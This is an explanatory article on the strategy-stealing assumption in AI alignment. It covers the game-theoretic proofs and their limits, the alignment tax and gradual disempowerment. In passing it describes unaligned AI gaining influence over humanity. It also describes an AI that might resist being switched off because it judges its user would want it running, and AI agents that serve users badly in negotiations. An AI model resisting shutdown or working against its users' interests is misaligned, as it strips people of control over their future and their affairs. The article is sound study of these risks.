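# The strategy-stealing assumption: whether aligned AI would let every group keep its share of influence

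## What does the strategy-stealing assumption claim?

The strategy-stealing assumption is a premise in arguments about how people would fare in a world they share with powerful artificial intelligence. Roughly, it says that people whose AI systems serve them can gain as much influence over the long-run future, relative to what they start with, as AI systems that serve no one. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), named the premise in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post on an online forum for that field.

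He starts with a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of all resources and humans control the other 99, and asks whether humans could expect 99 per cent of the future to go to things they care about. He divides the humans into 99 groups, each holding as much as the AI holds. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred competitors are in the same position, so each should end up with 1 per cent of the total on average. The human groups together therefore keep their 99 per cent. They need no agreement to do this, and groups that did cooperate might do better still, for instance by shutting the AI down together. The symmetry argument goes back to Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*.

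The argument's key step, "as effectively as the AI does", relies on the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Size is measured in resources, so a small, rich group can count as the same size as a large, poor one.

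### The terms

Flexible influence is anything whose use its holder can decide later, such as money, computing power or political authority. Christiano included "flexible" in the definition because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI with one fixed goal could put everything it owns into machinery useful only for that goal. Humans following the same plan would need to end up with resources they could still use for other purposes. So the assumption is a claim about skill and also a claim that good plans for shaping the far future can be converted into good plans for acquiring flexible resources.

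Christiano's definition of alignment is fairly modest. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he defined intent alignment as an AI trying to do what its user wants it to do. An aligned AI can still fail at this, and its user need not be decent or represent anyone else. An AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned in this sense, and whatever influence it gathers belongs to the dictator. Unaligned AI pursues goals that no human group intended.

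A share is a group's fraction of all influence, or of one stated resource such as wealth. Shares are relative, so a group whose wealth doubles while the world's wealth quadruples has lost half its share, though it may be living better than ever. The essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes AI risk entirely in these terms. Humanity now holds 100 per cent of the power, and the fear is that it will at some point lose this power and AI systems will hold roughly all of it. The essay argues that since people do not want to give up power, they would first have to hand some over by mistake, in a way they cannot reverse. This argument is reassuring only to the extent that the strategy-stealing assumption is true, because if an AI with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could outgrow everyone else, one small mistake would be enough for humanity to lose its power.

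In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai said that the word "assumption" made the idea sound like something the post took to be true, when the proposal seemed to be that researchers should work to make it true. Christiano replied that he meant a premise for use in other arguments. For example, someone might defend a way of building AI by showing that it leads to an acceptable outcome if the assumption holds. Dai then pointed out that such a defence needs more than the definition, which covers who holds influence but not how they use it. The world and human values must also be such that a proportionate amount of flexible influence is enough for things to go well, and people can hold 99 per cent of all influence and waste it. Christiano shared at least part of that worry. He wrote of people who do not understand or care about the long-term future, and of AI giving them new opportunities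 to spoil it.

### Why Christiano thought it plausible

Christiano argued for the assumption but did not claim to prove it. His first reason is that, apart from causing or preventing extinction, people today affect the long-run future mainly by changing how much weight each party's preferences carry in choosing among possible outcomes. They have little effect on which outcomes are physically possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect, and settling space some decades sooner or later makes little difference over astronomical stretches of time. If so, a party's prospects depend on how much influence it can gain.

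The second reason is that anyone can seemingly copy the methods others use to gain influence. Suppose an unaligned AI finds a profitable way to trade or run a mine. An aligned AI can do the same and give the profit to its user. The profit does not depend on how its owner plans to use it. Most ways of gathering resources seem to share this feature, so humans with aligned AI should be able to keep pace to the extent that long-run influence comes from resources.

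He acknowledged that other strategies fit the argument less well. For example, a person might gain influence for their values by preferring to work with people who already share them. Someone else can copy that strategy only if their own values are about as common. So a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but the minority cannot always copy the majority's. This may reassure humans if they hold 99 per cent of resources, but it is much less reassuring for any particular small group of humans.

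### Where the name comes from

The phrase "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of two-player games, particularly Hex. Players take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so the game cannot end in a draw.

John Nash proved that the first player in Hex can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could use it too. They would place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then play as if they were the second player, with the colours swapped and the board reflected to match. If the strategy called for the cell under the ignored stone, they would place a new stone elsewhere and ignore that one instead. An extra stone never hurts a player in Hex, so both players would be guaranteed to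 win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no winning strategy. Because Hex is finite and has no draws, chance or hidden information, one of the players must have a winning strategy, so it must be the first.

As *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) explains, the proof works because the players have matching moves and an extra stone can't hurt its owner. It needs both conditions. Chess has positions in which the player to move would much rather pass. In modern Go, the second player receives compensation points, so the two sides no longer start from symmetric positions. A group of humans and an AI system are less symmetric than two Go players, and no theorem shows that an extra resource or action can never leave a group worse off.

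Even in a perfectly symmetrical world, the Hex proof would not establish Christiano's claim, because it applies to a different kind of contest. Hex has two players who take turns, and only one can win. Christiano describes many parties who act at the same time and end up with shares of influence. Taken literally, the Hex result would be discouraging for him, since the player who moves first can take everything even though both have the same stones and board.

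The assumption borrows only one step from Nash, that if a good strategy exists for an opponent in a position like yours, a counterpart exists for you. Neither Nash's argument nor the assumption involves actually stealing a strategy. When Dai asked how an aligned AI could copy a plan it might not be able to observe or understand, Christiano replied that he imagined it using whatever procedure led its rival to the plan, rather than watching the rival. Dai thought "strategy matching" would be a better name.

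One limitation of the Hex proof does have a counterpart in the AI case. In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Greg Bodwin and Ofer Grossman (2019) stress that arguments of this type do not seem to yield a winning first move. For two families of games in which mathematicians use such arguments, they proved that finding a winning strategy is PSPACE-hard, meaning that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve the problem. A player can know that a winning strategy exists and still have no practical way to find it. Human groups that want to keep their share of influence need the strategy itself, so their AI has to be about as good at finding it as the unaligned AI is.

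### A majority's share and every group's share

People who invoke the assumption may mean either of two claims. The original, the majority claim, is that humans who together hold most resources and have aligned AI keep their combined share against unaligned AI. The wider, every-group claim is that each human group with aligned AI keeps its share against every other group, human or not. A small country would then keep its share against a large one, and a family with modest savings would keep its share against a billionaire.

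The majority claim can be true while the wider claim is badly false. If one of the 99 human groups absorbed the other 98, humans would still hold 99 per cent of all influence, because whatever one human group loses to another cancels out in the total. For Christiano's argument to work, human groups must keep up with the AI on average, but they need not keep up with one another. His remark that minorities cannot always copy majorities counts against the wider claim.

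The wider claim matters because people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*. On their account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes that need and weakens people's influence as voters and consumers. Workers no longer receive most of the income. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, and those with economic power can use it to gain political and cultural power, which in turn protects their economic power. All this can happen even if every AI system follows its instructions. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but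 their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They fear that the process could become irreversible and even end in human extinction, and they argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to stop it.

Relative disempowerment is a loss in share of influence, which the every-group claim rules out for groups with aligned AI. If that claim held, aligned AI in enough hands would protect people's relative position without new taxes, ownership rules or forms of representation, because each household, firm and country would get from its AI whatever strategy its competitors had found. The majority claim doesn't imply this protection, since it could hold even if a few people owned nearly everything. Whether alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment is still disputed.

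Christiano himself listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and concluded that it "isn't really true" but is a useful approximation. Some concern people and their institutions. Aligned AI or well-behaved institutions may be harder to build, and values may drift over generations. People also need to stay alive, can be manipulated, and want things besides influence. The rest concern competition between groups. Some values may be easier to argue for, threats may work in bargaining, and reckless parties may gain on careful ones. AI systems may also coordinate more easily, and simulated worlds may distort the reasoning of those who take them seriously.

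An approximation's usefulness depends on the claim it has to support. Suppose a disadvantage leaves all 99 human groups with half of what the AI achieves from the same start. The AI's final share rises from 1 per cent to about 2, and humans still hold 98. If the same disadvantage falls on just one human group, that group's share drops from 1 per cent to about half of 1 per cent, so an error that hardly affects the majority halves the small group's position. Repeated errors also matter to the majority. If all the human groups repeatedly fall behind the AI by half, the AI holds more than half of everything after the seventh time. Christiano relied on this difference between a single disadvantage and a repeated one when he judged that AI systems which care more about the far future than people do would gain only "a one-time advantage".

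## What can be proved about a majority keeping its share?

Christiano's inference from 99 groups to 99 per cent of the future relies on a proof by Jessica Taylor about a simple kind of game. The proof works for large majorities but guarantees nothing for smaller groups. Taylor also constructed a game in which a minority loses almost everything even though the rules treat all players equally.

### Taylor's game

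In this game, n players simultaneously choose one action each from the same list, then divide a fixed prize. When the game is applied to Christiano's world, each player represents an equal unit of resources, so an actor with 3 per cent of everything counts as three players out of a hundred. The division depends on the players' actions, a₁ to aₙ, and on some fact about the world, x, which the players may not know, such as which of two untested technologies will work. Player i receives the share sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ). Taylor calls this a unit-sum game because the shares are never negative and add up to one.

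The game is symmetric if shares depend on what the players do and not on who they are. If two players swap actions, they also swap shares, and everyone else's share stays the same. With three players, for example, s₁(x, a, b, c) = s₂(x, b, a, c), because in both cases the share belongs to whoever plays a while the others play b and c. The general formula in Taylor's post relabels the players in the wrong direction, the same error that Ham (2013) points out in an older economics paper in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*. Ham proves that with three or more players the faulty formula forces all payoffs to be equal, so every player would get 1/n whatever anyone did. Taylor's proofs use the condition she intended, so the error doesn't affect them.

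A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy gives a probability to each combination of actions its members might take, so members can coordinate their random choices. For example, two players might toss one coin and both play red on heads and blue on tails.

### Why copying protects a large majority

Suppose a coalition contains at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, and knows the policy of everyone outside it. By Taylor's Theorem 2, the coalition then has a policy that wins at least (k−1)/k of the prize on average over everyone's random choices. This holds whatever x turns out to be.

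The proof treats all the outsiders as one rival group of m players. The rival has at most 1/k of the players, so n is at least km and the coalition has at least (k−1)m members. The coalition can therefore form k−1 teams of m players each, with any leftover members taking a fixed action. Each team draws its actions at random from the rival's policy, independently of the other teams and of the rival.

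If one team and the rival trade places, player for player, each combination of actions remains as likely as before, because both groups draw their actions from the same probabilities. The payoffs don't change either, because the rules don't depend on players' names. The team and the rival therefore have the same expected total share, e. This holds for every team, so there are k groups, including the rival, that each have an expected share of e. The whole prize is 1 and the leftover players can't receive less than zero, so ke is at most 1 and e is at most 1/k. The coalition gets everything the rival does not, so its expected share is at least 1 − 1/k, or (k−1)/k.

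In Christiano's example the rival is one player in a hundred, so k is 100 and the 99 human players expect at least 99 per cent. They don't have to know anything about x. They bet on the same technology as the rival AI, so they don't lose any of their share to it even if the bet is wrong. Taylor was interested in this because it would let a majority of aligned AI systems do well even with poor judgement about unknown facts.

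The guarantee rises in steps as a coalition grows. A coalition with 60 per cent of the players has more than a half but less than two-thirds, so the theorem guarantees it only a half. A coalition with less than half the players can't form even one full copy of its rival, so the theorem guarantees it nothing.

### Why a minority has no such protection

Taylor's Theorem 1 shows that this gap exists. For any number of players, she describes a symmetric game in which any coalition of more than half the players can get arbitrarily close to the whole prize.

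In one game, each of n players names a number from 1 to 1,000. The players who named the most popular number split the prize equally, and the lower number wins a tie. A majority coalition picks a number at random and has all its members name it, which makes that number the most popular. An outsider who can't see the choice has one chance in a thousand of naming the same number. An outsider who does name it splits the prize with more than half of all players, and so gets less than 2/n of it. There are fewer than n/2 outsiders, so together they expect less than a thousandth of the prize. With a million numbers to choose from, they expect less than a millionth.

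A group with 49 per cent of the players could thus end up with next to nothing, although the rules treat everyone alike. Even if the group knows the majority's policy, which is to pick a number at random and have all its members name it, copying that policy doesn't help. The group would have to know which number the majority picked, because its own random number will almost never match.

Taylor doubted that a large coalition could keep such a secret, since a small coalition would probably find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. Her copying proof avoids this problem because the teams don't need to share a secret, though the members of each team must coordinate with each other as well as the rival's members do. The distinction also matters elsewhere in game theory. *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker* (Buck, Babyak and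 colleagues, 2024) studies symmetric games in which all the players but one form a coalition against the remaining player, and distinguishes what the coalition can win with full communication from what it can win with partial communication.

The wider claim, that every group can keep its share, therefore can't be a theorem about symmetric games. Suppose one of the 99 human groups copies the unaligned AI while the other 98 do as they please. By the same trading-places argument, the copier and the AI have equal expected shares, provided that nobody else's choices depend on which of them is which. But both shares may be close to zero, as they would be if the other 98 groups agreed on a secret number.

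### The five-player colour game

Subtracting 1/n from every share makes Taylor's game zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Stuart Armstrong showed that a majority can lose such a game, even though part of it could behave exactly as the minority does.

In his game, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone on the more popular colour pays 1, and the players on the less popular colour divide the money equally. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays. Suppose two players form a pair and choose different colours. The other three can respond in four ways:

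| The trio's choices | Players on blue / red | Pair's total | Trio's total | Trio's share in unit-sum form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three blue | 4 / 1 | +3 | −3 | 0% |
| Two blue, one red | 3 / 2 | +½ | −½ | 50% |
| One blue, two red | 2 / 3 | +½ | −½ | 50% |
| Three red | 1 / 4 | +3 | −3 | 0% |

If the trio puts two members on blue and one on red, and the pair puts one on each, the three players on blue lose 1 each and the two on red gain 1½ each. Overall, the pair gains ½ and the trio loses ½. The trio can't do better by choosing at random, or even by seeing the pair's colours before it moves, because the table already covers every choice it has.

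Adding 1 to each player's payoff and dividing by 5 turns the payoffs into shares. Nobody can lose more than 1, so no share is negative, and the five shares add up to one. The trio's total share is (−½ + 3)/5, or one half. So 60 per cent of the players get 50 per cent of the prize, which is exactly what Taylor's theorem guarantees them, and no theorem could guarantee such a coalition more in every symmetric game.

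Only one member of the trio loses. The other two choose one colour each, as the pair does, and together they also gain ½. The third member loses 1, which equals the combined gains of the other four players. The two who gain would do better to leave the trio and keep their winnings. Each pair would then hold half the prize, and the fifth player, who began as one of five equal players, would have nothing whichever colour they chose.

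Armstrong extended the game to a rival of any size m by offering m colours and having each rival player choose a different one. The majority's best result then equals Taylor's bound for every combination of sizes, so the bound can't be improved for any of them. This is a serious limit for slim majorities, since a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can be stuck with half of the prize. Against a rival with about 1 per cent of the players, the majority loses at most about a hundredth of a percentage point. Armstrong's rules are rather artificial, because they penalise players for making a popular choice. The game limits what anyone can prove about all symmetric games, but it doesn't predict how a 60 per cent coalition would fare in an actual economy.

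### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem supports Christiano's inference from equal effectiveness to an unchanged combined share, but it can't support the strategy-stealing assumption, because Taylor's game assumes equal effectiveness. Every player has the same list of actions, and each action works equally well for anyone. Whether humans with aligned AI are in that position is the point in dispute. A commenter on *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* objects that people often cite the assumption as though it were a theorem. Taylor's proof also needs a fixed total, which the game in that post's own example lacks.

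A small asymmetry can be enough to upset the result if it repeats. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI systems that give some of their resources to humans and grow by reinvesting the rest. If all the systems care about humans equally, there is an equilibrium in which each gives away the same fraction, every share stays constant, and the human share does not fall. But if one system cares too little to give anything while humans receive more than a certain amount, it reinvests everything and its resources grow relative to those of the givers. Eventually the givers hold too little to keep what humans receive above that amount.

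Besides symmetry, the coalition needs to know the rival's policy, which can be harder than it sounds. If the rival has discovered x and bases its actions on it, the coalition's teams must copy those actions. They can do this without knowing x only if they can observe the rival well enough to make up for not knowing it.

Taylor's proof also requires the rival to stick to its policy, because the coalition chooses its own policy after seeing the rival's. A rival that expected this might change course. In principle, the majority can avoid this problem if x is known and the list of actions is finite. The two coalitions are then two players in a game with a fixed total, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the majority one policy that secures the same fraction against every policy the rival could adopt. Taylor's proof was attractive because separate groups could simply copy the rival, but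 here the majority would have to work out the policy for itself, and it might have to act as one body with a common source of secret random choices.

Finally, an action must mean the same thing in different places. Taylor herself noted that the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location. A firm in the mountains, for example, would gain nothing by copying a coastal firm that grew rich by building a harbour. She therefore suggested reading each "action" as a method for turning one's own circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. The mountain firm would copy the method that led its rival to build a harbour, and might end up digging a tunnel. But Taylor did not think it obvious how to extract such a method from another agent's behaviour, and she left this for further work.

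*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a post on the same forum, argues that these results give Christiano's model little support. It objects that Theorem 1 concerns one very specific type of game, and that Theorem 2 assumes both a coalition of a certain size and advance knowledge of the other players' strategies. It adds that the conditions do not hold even approximately in many commonly imagined scenarios of rapid AI progress. It recommends keeping strategy-stealing only as an aid to intuition about competition. The objection to Theorem 2 is sound. However, the post treats Theorem 1 as narrow support for the idea that coalitions get power in proportion to their size. The theorem is evidence against that idea, because a coalition with 51 per cent takes nearly everything in its game.

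### Later results for smaller groups

Later work in game theory has examined when a single player can guarantee an equal share, which is a small-scale version of the every-group claim. *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) shows that in a finite symmetric zero-sum game, a lone player can force an equal share against all the others combined if and only if the game has a "strong" symmetric equilibrium. This is a strategy such that, when everyone uses it, no group of players can raise its joint return by switching together. Many games have no such strategy, including Taylor's number-naming game.

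In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that a lone player can secure an equal share over many rounds of the game if all the opponents use the same strategy and change it slowly enough for the player to learn it and respond. In the worst case, both conditions are necessary.

The counterexamples use three players and two options. In the first, a player who is alone in the minority wins 1 and the other two lose ½ each. If one opponent always plays 0 and the other always plays 1, the third player matches one of them whichever option they choose, and loses ½ every time. The opponents don't need to communicate. The second example reverses the payoffs, so the player in the minority loses 1 and the other two win ½ each. The two opponents always use the same strategy as each other but can adapt it to the third player's. They both choose whichever option the third player is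 less likely to choose, so that player loses at least ½ on average.

When both conditions hold, the player can limit its losses by repeating, each round, what one of the opponents did in the round before. Ge and colleagues show that over T rounds the average loss is at most (V+1)/T, where V measures the total effect of the opponents' strategy changes on the player's payoffs. If V is 9 over a thousand rounds, the player loses at most 0.01 a round on average, in a game where payoffs range from −1 to 1. No method can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss, except by a constant factor.

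They defend the two conditions with the examples of casinos and online gaming platforms. Someone who meets random strangers from a huge pool is in effect playing against the pool's average strategy, which won't shift much in response to one person. A contest for long-run influence is unlikely to resemble this, because the main competitors would be few, would know one another, and could adjust to what a particular small group was doing.

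Another line of research puts no limit on the rival's cunning but mostly restricts the contest to two players. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, found that in many symmetric two-player games, including models of arms races and price competition, a player who imitates the best recent action can hardly be beaten. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) calls imitation "essentially unbeatable" if the imitator's total deficit never exceeds the largest payoff gap possible in one round. The exceptions resemble rock-paper-scissors. After paper wins, the imitator plays paper, and a rival who expects this plays scissors. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) reports that, in repeated two-player games, such cycles are the only thing that keeps a player from being unbeatable by copying the opponent's last action whenever the opponent did better. It also reports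 that researchers have recently identified a class of games with more players in which this rule is unbeatable.

These results are encouraging for a group facing one rival of its own size, because the group does not need to know the rival's plans in advance. However, "unbeatable" means only that the imitator does not fall behind that rival by more than it can lose in one bad round. That loss is minor in a long series but could be fatal if a single round decides the contest.

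Christiano's aligned AI would work out its rival's strategy without watching the rival. Ge and colleagues tested a similar approach called self-play, a standard way of training game-playing AI in which a system practises against copies of itself. In the three-player game that rewards the majority, they had both opponents choose the second option 51 per cent of the time, which made that option the better choice. Systems trained by self-play from scratch settled on the first option in 52 per cent of runs. Starting the training from the opponents' actual strategy barely helped, reducing this to between 42 and 50 per cent. A method that kept responding to the actual opponents chose correctly every time. They designed the game to expose this weakness, and the wrong choice lowered the score by only about 0.01 a round. In a 30-player game that they also designed, self-play lost more than 12 points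 a round while the responsive method gained 1. The self-play systems had found a strategy that works well when everyone else uses it too, but the other players were using a different one.

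## Can people with aligned AI copy what their rivals do?

In Taylor's theorem, every player has the same list of actions. In the real world, a group can use a rival's strategy only if it understands the strategy and is able to carry it out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates both requirements with competing hedge funds. A fund can make its strategy hard to understand by hiding its methods. Even if a competitor knows that the fund earns high returns by training a machine-learning model on past prices, it may have no engineers who could train one.

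Skill and knowledge of a rival's methods can substitute for each other. A fund with its rival's source code and data could run the same program without good engineers. A fund with excellent staff hardly needs to know what its rival does, because the staff may find equally good methods if simply told to "make as much money as possible". Christiano expects aligned AI to put people in the position of the well-staffed fund, so he thinks the AI doesn't need to watch its rival. People whose own AI can't plan that well would need the equivalent of the source code. The essay suggests that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI systems, could help provide this.

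Copying a way of thinking can succeed where copying a series of actions would fail. In the essay's example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips might gain power if all humans died, but humans can't gain power that way. An aligned AI could instead apply the paperclip AI's method of reasoning to the humans' situation and arrive at a different plan, such as a way to defend them. Taylor likewise suggested that agents copy each other's methods for making plans. However, this only makes the two sides equally good at planning. Humans still fall behind if the best plan open to the paperclip AI gains more than the best plan open to them.

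### Planning for a user who makes mistakes

Wei Dai doubted that an aligned AI could use its rival's method of planning. An unaligned AI plans towards a fixed long-term goal. The AI that Christiano hoped to build instead serves its user's near-term wishes and lets people correct it, a property called corrigibility. But users make many mistakes about what would serve them in the long run. Dai argued that an AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that plans freely, especially if unaligned AIs are around to exploit them. For example, users may not understand a complicated strategy, and an AI that acts only on what its user understands can't use a strategy that no human could follow.

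Christiano replied to Dai that he was imagining a user who asks the AI to make money and to ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than one who says "start a car company". Better still, the user could ask for influence to use however they later choose. An AI with that request can look as far ahead as its rival does. Even if it understood nothing else about its user, it could look for a strategy that would help with many different long-term goals.

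Dai then asked what would happen if the user didn't realise the value of some resource, such as a strategic location, a reputation, or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano thought the general argument would be enough, since a user who expects other parties' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather the same ones. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may know that the program is getting into better positions, but you can't do anything about it unless you let your own AI choose all your moves.

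He also suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses. Christiano described narrow wishes, like scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, when arguing that such AI would be safe, but a very broad wish for influence when arguing that it would be competitive. The case for trusting an AI to schedule an appointment may not apply to an AI amassing power for someone. Christiano answered that the narrow designs were meant as steps in training, and that the AI people actually used would learn from an even smarter AI, which would know as much as the unaligned systems about which resources are worth having.

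Christiano added that he meant the wishes a user would have on reflection, because people often can't tell whether they are in control of a situation. Dai pointed out that an AI serving such wishes might resist a user who tried to switch it off if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano conceded that designers might want to make AI always accept correction, even when users would on reflection prefer otherwise.

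Christiano's reply removes the apparent contradiction. Wanting influence that stays under your control is a near-term preference, and an AI can serve it without explaining every step. The reply doesn't settle whether anyone can build an AI that understands "under your control" as its user would when its plans are too complex for the user to check. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and he thought his approach was most likely to fail because the AI wasn't. Keeping a user in control may also slow an aligned AI down, and an unaligned rival doesn't have that constraint.

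### The alignment tax

Any such loss of speed is part of the alignment tax, the performance or money that people give up to make an AI system aligned. The first of Christiano's eleven ways the assumption could fail is that people can't align their AI, or can do so only by making it less capable. Unaligned AI would then have an advantage in thinking that people can't copy. In the discussion under *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, a defender of the assumption agrees that people can't copy strategies effectively without alignment, and limits his claim to a world that has solved it almost completely.

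If humans held most resources, they could easily absorb a one-time tax, but a tax on growth compounds. Suppose humans hold 99 per cent of resources and an unaligned AI holds 1 per cent. If the AI's resources grow by 10 per cent a year and the tax holds human growth to 9 per cent, the AI catches up after about 500 years. If the tax cuts human growth to 5 per cent, it catches up in just under a century.

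Recent AI safety work suggests that the tax is heavier for some kinds of work than others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers systems that care only about scoring well on their current task. It predicts that they won't be useful enough early on for crucial problems of safety and strategy, because they try to do well only in ways that people can easily verify. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI that largely wants to help, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work too sloppy to reduce the risk from later systems, and calls this "somewhat similar to the current situation". These are judgements and don't measure the size of the tax. If they are right, though, the tax is heaviest on the long-range strategic work that people would need to keep up with an unaligned planner.

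### AI that serves some goals better than others

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed a version of the assumption that concerns whether AI is better at pursuing some goals than others. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, he calls an AI system, or a method of training one, compatible with strategy-stealing if it is about equally good at pursuing all the goals people might give it. He says this is essentially the same as "value-neutrality", a term he introduced earlier.

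To make "equally good" precise, he needs a measure that works for easy and hard goals alike. He imagines ranking all possible actions by how well they serve a goal U, and then choosing at random from the top fraction q. The smaller q is, the better the choice tends to be. For a given AI system M, let q* be the smallest fraction for which this procedure is at least as good as M. The system's optimisation power for that goal, in bits, is

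opt_U(M) = −log₂ q*

For example, a system that does as well as a random pick from the best 1/32 of actions has 5 bits, and one that does as well as a random pick from roughly the best millionth has 20 bits. A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of this number across the goals is small. Because the measure uses rank, a system doesn't score badly on a goal just because the goal is hard for anyone to achieve.

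Hubinger's example of failure is an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, asks. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money, but also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in good shape. Profit is easy to measure, so training can make an AI very good at increasing it. The other goals are harder to measure, and the AI may be much worse at them. Pichai might then give the AI a lot of power to make money without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. He might also do so knowingly, because Google has to compete with companies that use similar systems. In the formula, this AI might have 20 bits for profit and 5 for the state of the world.

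Nobody in this example loses anything to an unaligned AI or another group. Hubinger's version compares the different things one party wants, rather than comparing parties as Christiano's does, so it still applies in a world with only one kind of AI. It also shows how people could keep their whole share of influence, measured in money and computing power, and still get less and less of what they care about.

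One reader of Hubinger's work asked why people couldn't tell the AI not to push too hard on the goals it understands until it understands the rest. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, could do this if Google had no competitors. With competitors, he would give up profit until the AI understood his other goals, and Google would fall behind any company that didn't wait.

Hubinger's condition is also not enough for Christiano's purposes. An AI that was equally bad at everything would satisfy it, and its users would still lose to a rival with a better system. People need AI that serves their various goals equally well, and about as well as the rival's AI serves the rival's goals.

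### People who do not ask for advice

Good AI doesn't help people who never consult it or who ignore its advice. In a debate over gradual disempowerment, one commenter argued that these people would lose influence but those who listened would keep theirs, so humanity as a whole would lose only once. The commenter was applying Christiano's point that unaligned AI gains only a one-time advantage from people who care little about the far future. The commenter acknowledged that if only 1 per cent of people listened properly, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but hoped that the listeners would help others to listen too.

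The size of the loss depends on who gains from it. Suppose again that humans start with 99 per cent of resources, and that those who ignore advice end up with nothing while everyone else grows at the same rate. If the people who follow the advice hold half of human resources, humans finish with about 98 per cent of the total. If they hold only a hundredth, they start with 0.99 per cent against the AI's 1 per cent, and humans finish with slightly less than half. In both cases the people who ignored the advice lose everything, so the argument supports the majority claim much more than the every-group claim.

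Christiano was more worried about people who give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Humans would still finish with 98.9 per cent if the owners of a tenth of human resources stopped competing, but with only 89 per cent if those owners gave that tenth to the AI.

Some problems can also be solved only if almost everyone acts sensibly. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, gives the example of countries or companies racing to weaken their oversight of AI. If half the people in charge let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to stop the race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. Byrnes half-seriously proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies foolish preferences does not create wisdom. A user may want above all to avoid hard questions or protect a cherished belief, and an AI that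 does as it is told may let them. Developers could train AI to favour the preferences that people would endorse on reflection, but the wisdom would then come from the developers, and users would have less control.

Ryan Greenblatt, who defends the assumption, thinks self-interest will be enough to make shareholders, board members and government officials ask whether a planned change would make them lose power. If an AI that honestly serves them says it would, they will choose something else, which they can do without anyone's cooperation. He expects at least some people to keep power this way, though he accepts that power might be very unequally distributed among humans. One critic replied that AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, so organisations that wait hours or weeks for humans to reach an informed decision will fall behind their competitors. Greenblatt answered that people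 could let their AI run things and still ask it for advice. That works if the AI is well aligned with them, but it does little for people who have no position of power to protect.

### When one side has the better negotiator

People who do ask may get their advice from a weaker AI than their rivals have. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, an essay by a co-author of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, points out that if every person had an AI representative, states and corporations would have them too, and could spend far more on computing power. Someone who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but both sides still rely on human brains, and one person can sometimes outsmart another. The author expects a cheap personal AI to lose to a corporation's best model running at full power, but says there isn't yet a good theory of how such differences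 affect outcomes. The essay urges people with high hopes for AI representatives to study how unequal AI systems bargain.

Several experiments have now had stronger and weaker AI models negotiate with each other. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine language models haggle over the prices of 50 products drawn from a set of electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The experiment tested five buyer's budgets and allowed at most 30 rounds of talks. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. The stronger models generally got better prices in both roles. As sellers, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5, the weakest model, and DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much as GPT-3.5. In a separate test with six sizes of one model,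 the larger versions did better as both buyers and sellers.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller changed it by up to 14.9 points. Strong bargainers did not always earn the most. The model o3 was the best at moving prices in its favour, but it closed fewer deals than average.

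Some agents also served their users badly whatever their opponent did. Buyers sometimes spent more than their budget or paid above the retail price, and sellers sometimes accepted less than the goods had cost. Buyers with generous budgets gave in more easily than buyers with tight ones, even though they were told to get the lowest price they could. These are small failures of alignment that benefited the other side.

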